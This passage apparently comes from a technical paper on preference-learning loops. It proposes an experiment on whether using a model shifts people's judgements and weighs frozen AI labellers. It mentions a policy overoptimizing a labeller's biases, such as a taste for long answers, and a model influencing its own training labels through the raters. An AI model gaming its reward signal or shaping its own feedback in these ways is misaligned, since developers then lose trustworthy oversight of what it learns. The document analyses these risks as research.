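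A fairly small experiment could test whether exposure to the model changes people's judgements. A developer could randomly assign people to use the model or not, and later ask both groups to judge the same pairs of answers. If exposure raised the preference for one answer from 51% to 61%, the developer would need about 385 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller effects would take more judgements, and the study would have to run longer to catch effects that take months to develop.

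### AI labellers

The most direct way to keep the label probabilities fixed is to replace people with an AI labeller whose weights, instructions and sampling settings never change. The probability of each label then depends only on the prompt and the two answers. This no longer holds if the language model being trained judges its own answers, because the judge then changes at every update.

With a frozen AI labeller, the theorems describe how quickly the loop learns that labeller's preferences, provided realizability and their other assumptions hold. Labels also cost much less, so some of the very large comparison counts are less of an obstacle. But r\* then represents the AI labeller's preferences rather than people's. If the labeller favours long answers, as UltraRM seems to, more labels will make the policy better at satisfying that preference. The loop can then overoptimize the labeller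 just as a policy overoptimizes a reward model fitted only once.

Developers can periodically check the AI labeller against people and revise its instructions. Each revision changes the distribution of labels for a given pair, but the developer knows when the change happened and can have the revised labeller judge the old pairs again. If the people who check the labeller have been using the model, though, their judgements may have changed, and revising the labeller to match them would let the model influence its own training labels again.
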